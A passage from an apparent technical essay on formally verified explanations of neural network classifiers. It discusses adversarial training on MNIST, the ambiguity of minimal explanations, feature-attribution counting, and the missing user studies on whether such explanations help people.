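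The third test compared a normally trained MNIST network with one trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors. The table gives the share of images that were robust with every pixel free to vary, followed by the average explanation size for the rest. Each entry uses 300 images at ε = 5%.

| Images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, classified correctly | 4%, 177 pixels | 52.3%, 128 pixels |
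| Original, classified incorrectly | 0.3%, 399 pixels | 2%, 311 pixels |
| Adversarial, classified correctly | 0%, 466 pixels | 6.7%, 299 pixels |
| Adversarial, classified incorrectly | 0%, 562 pixels | 0.3%, 536 pixels |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarial images from 24% to 83% and lowered it on original images by about one percentage point. For correctly classified original images, it reduced the average explanation size by 28%. This figure understates the change because it leaves out robust images, whose explanations are empty. The average falls from 170 to 61 pixels when those explanations are counted as zero pixels.

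Wu and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network needs to rely on fewer pixels. The results fit a simpler account, in which training made the network less sensitive to small changes, so more pixels could vary within the same margin. Halving every effect in the four-feature example would leave no features in its explanation at ε = 0.1, although the model would still rely on the same features in the same proportions.

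### Many explanations for one prediction

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on classifiers for graphs, states that minimality identifies the inputs the model relies on. The four-feature example contradicts this because the minimal explanation {2, 4} leaves out the most influential feature.

Asking for a minimum explanation does not remove the ambiguity either. In the earlier linear classifier with 784 equally important pixels, any 706 of them form a minimum explanation, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose them.

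One can ask whether a feature occurs in every minimal explanation or in at least one. It occurs in every one if changing it alone can change the prediction, which is easy to check. It occurs in at least one if some sufficient set of features stops being sufficient without it, and finding such a set may require a long search.

Testing a feature last in a deletion run only partly settles whether it occurs in a minimal explanation. In the four-feature example with the order 1, 2, 4, 3, feature 3 stays fixed and the explanation is {2, 3}, so feature 3 occurs in a minimal explanation. But with the order 2, 1, 4, 3, feature 3 becomes free. So if someone tests skin tone last in a diagnosis model and it becomes free, that one run does not rule out bias.

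Another response is to count explanations. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* weights each feature by the share of minimal explanations that contain it. In the example, the minimal explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so feature 2 gets a weight of two thirds and the others get one third each. Feature 2 therefore ranks above feature 1, even though feature 1 has the larger effect. Counting removes the dependence on the traversal order, but it measures how often a feature can help complete a proof rather than how much it influences the score.

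### Local robustness and reasons

With a small radius, an explanation mainly describes how quickly the margin can shrink around one input. Critics can fairly call this local robustness rather than the network's reasons for its prediction. As defenders usually reply, the proof certifies exactly this robustness with some features fixed, but the proof alone does not support calling the fixed pixels "reasons".

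Wang and colleagues add that the nearest rival class limits an ordinary explanation, even though that class may not be the dangerous one. ViTaX rules out one chosen class, and they state its result in "even if" form: even if these pixels change by ε, the network will not prefer "60 km/h" to "stop". This wording would also suit ordinary sufficient explanations, because it describes what can change without implying that the fixed pixels caused the prediction.

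### Small certificates and human understanding

Removing a feature from an explanation strengthens the certificate but does not necessarily help a reader, as the empty explanations of robust images show. Adding context could make an explanation easier to understand while weakening the certificate. Wu and colleagues use size as a proxy for quality but acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether it is the right measure.

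Explanations with hundreds of pixels are hard to read. Grouping pixels makes explanations look tidier but also makes them larger. FaVeX divides pixels into decisive and undecided ones, but this division depends on the traversal order. Prototype explanations use image parts instead of pixels, but often need hundreds of parts.

There seems to be no user study of verified explanations of neural networks, and Wu and colleagues leave human assessment to future work. Studies in related fields give only indirect evidence. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), participants explained a plan by pointing out differences between two models of the same task. Most chose to list every difference. When told to be brief, most gave the shortest complete explanation, but participants were less confident in their explanations. Participants wrote explanations rather than read them, so the study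 does not show which kind helps a reader.

*Explainable agency* (2024) tests which logical explanations readers prefer by showing them a simpler and a more complex one side by side for the same prediction. A similar study could compare verified explanations of different sizes, though people may prefer an explanation without understanding the network any better.

The word "abductive" may also lead readers to trust these explanations too much. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes abduction as generating several hypotheses, judging how plausible they are and choosing the best. A deletion algorithm, however, returns whichever minimal set its traversal order leads to, without comparing it with other minimal sets.

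A direct test would be to show people a network's verified explanations and then have them predict how it classifies altered images. A second group should see the same number of pixels chosen by the sensitivity ranking alone, because any benefit might come from the ranking rather than the proof.
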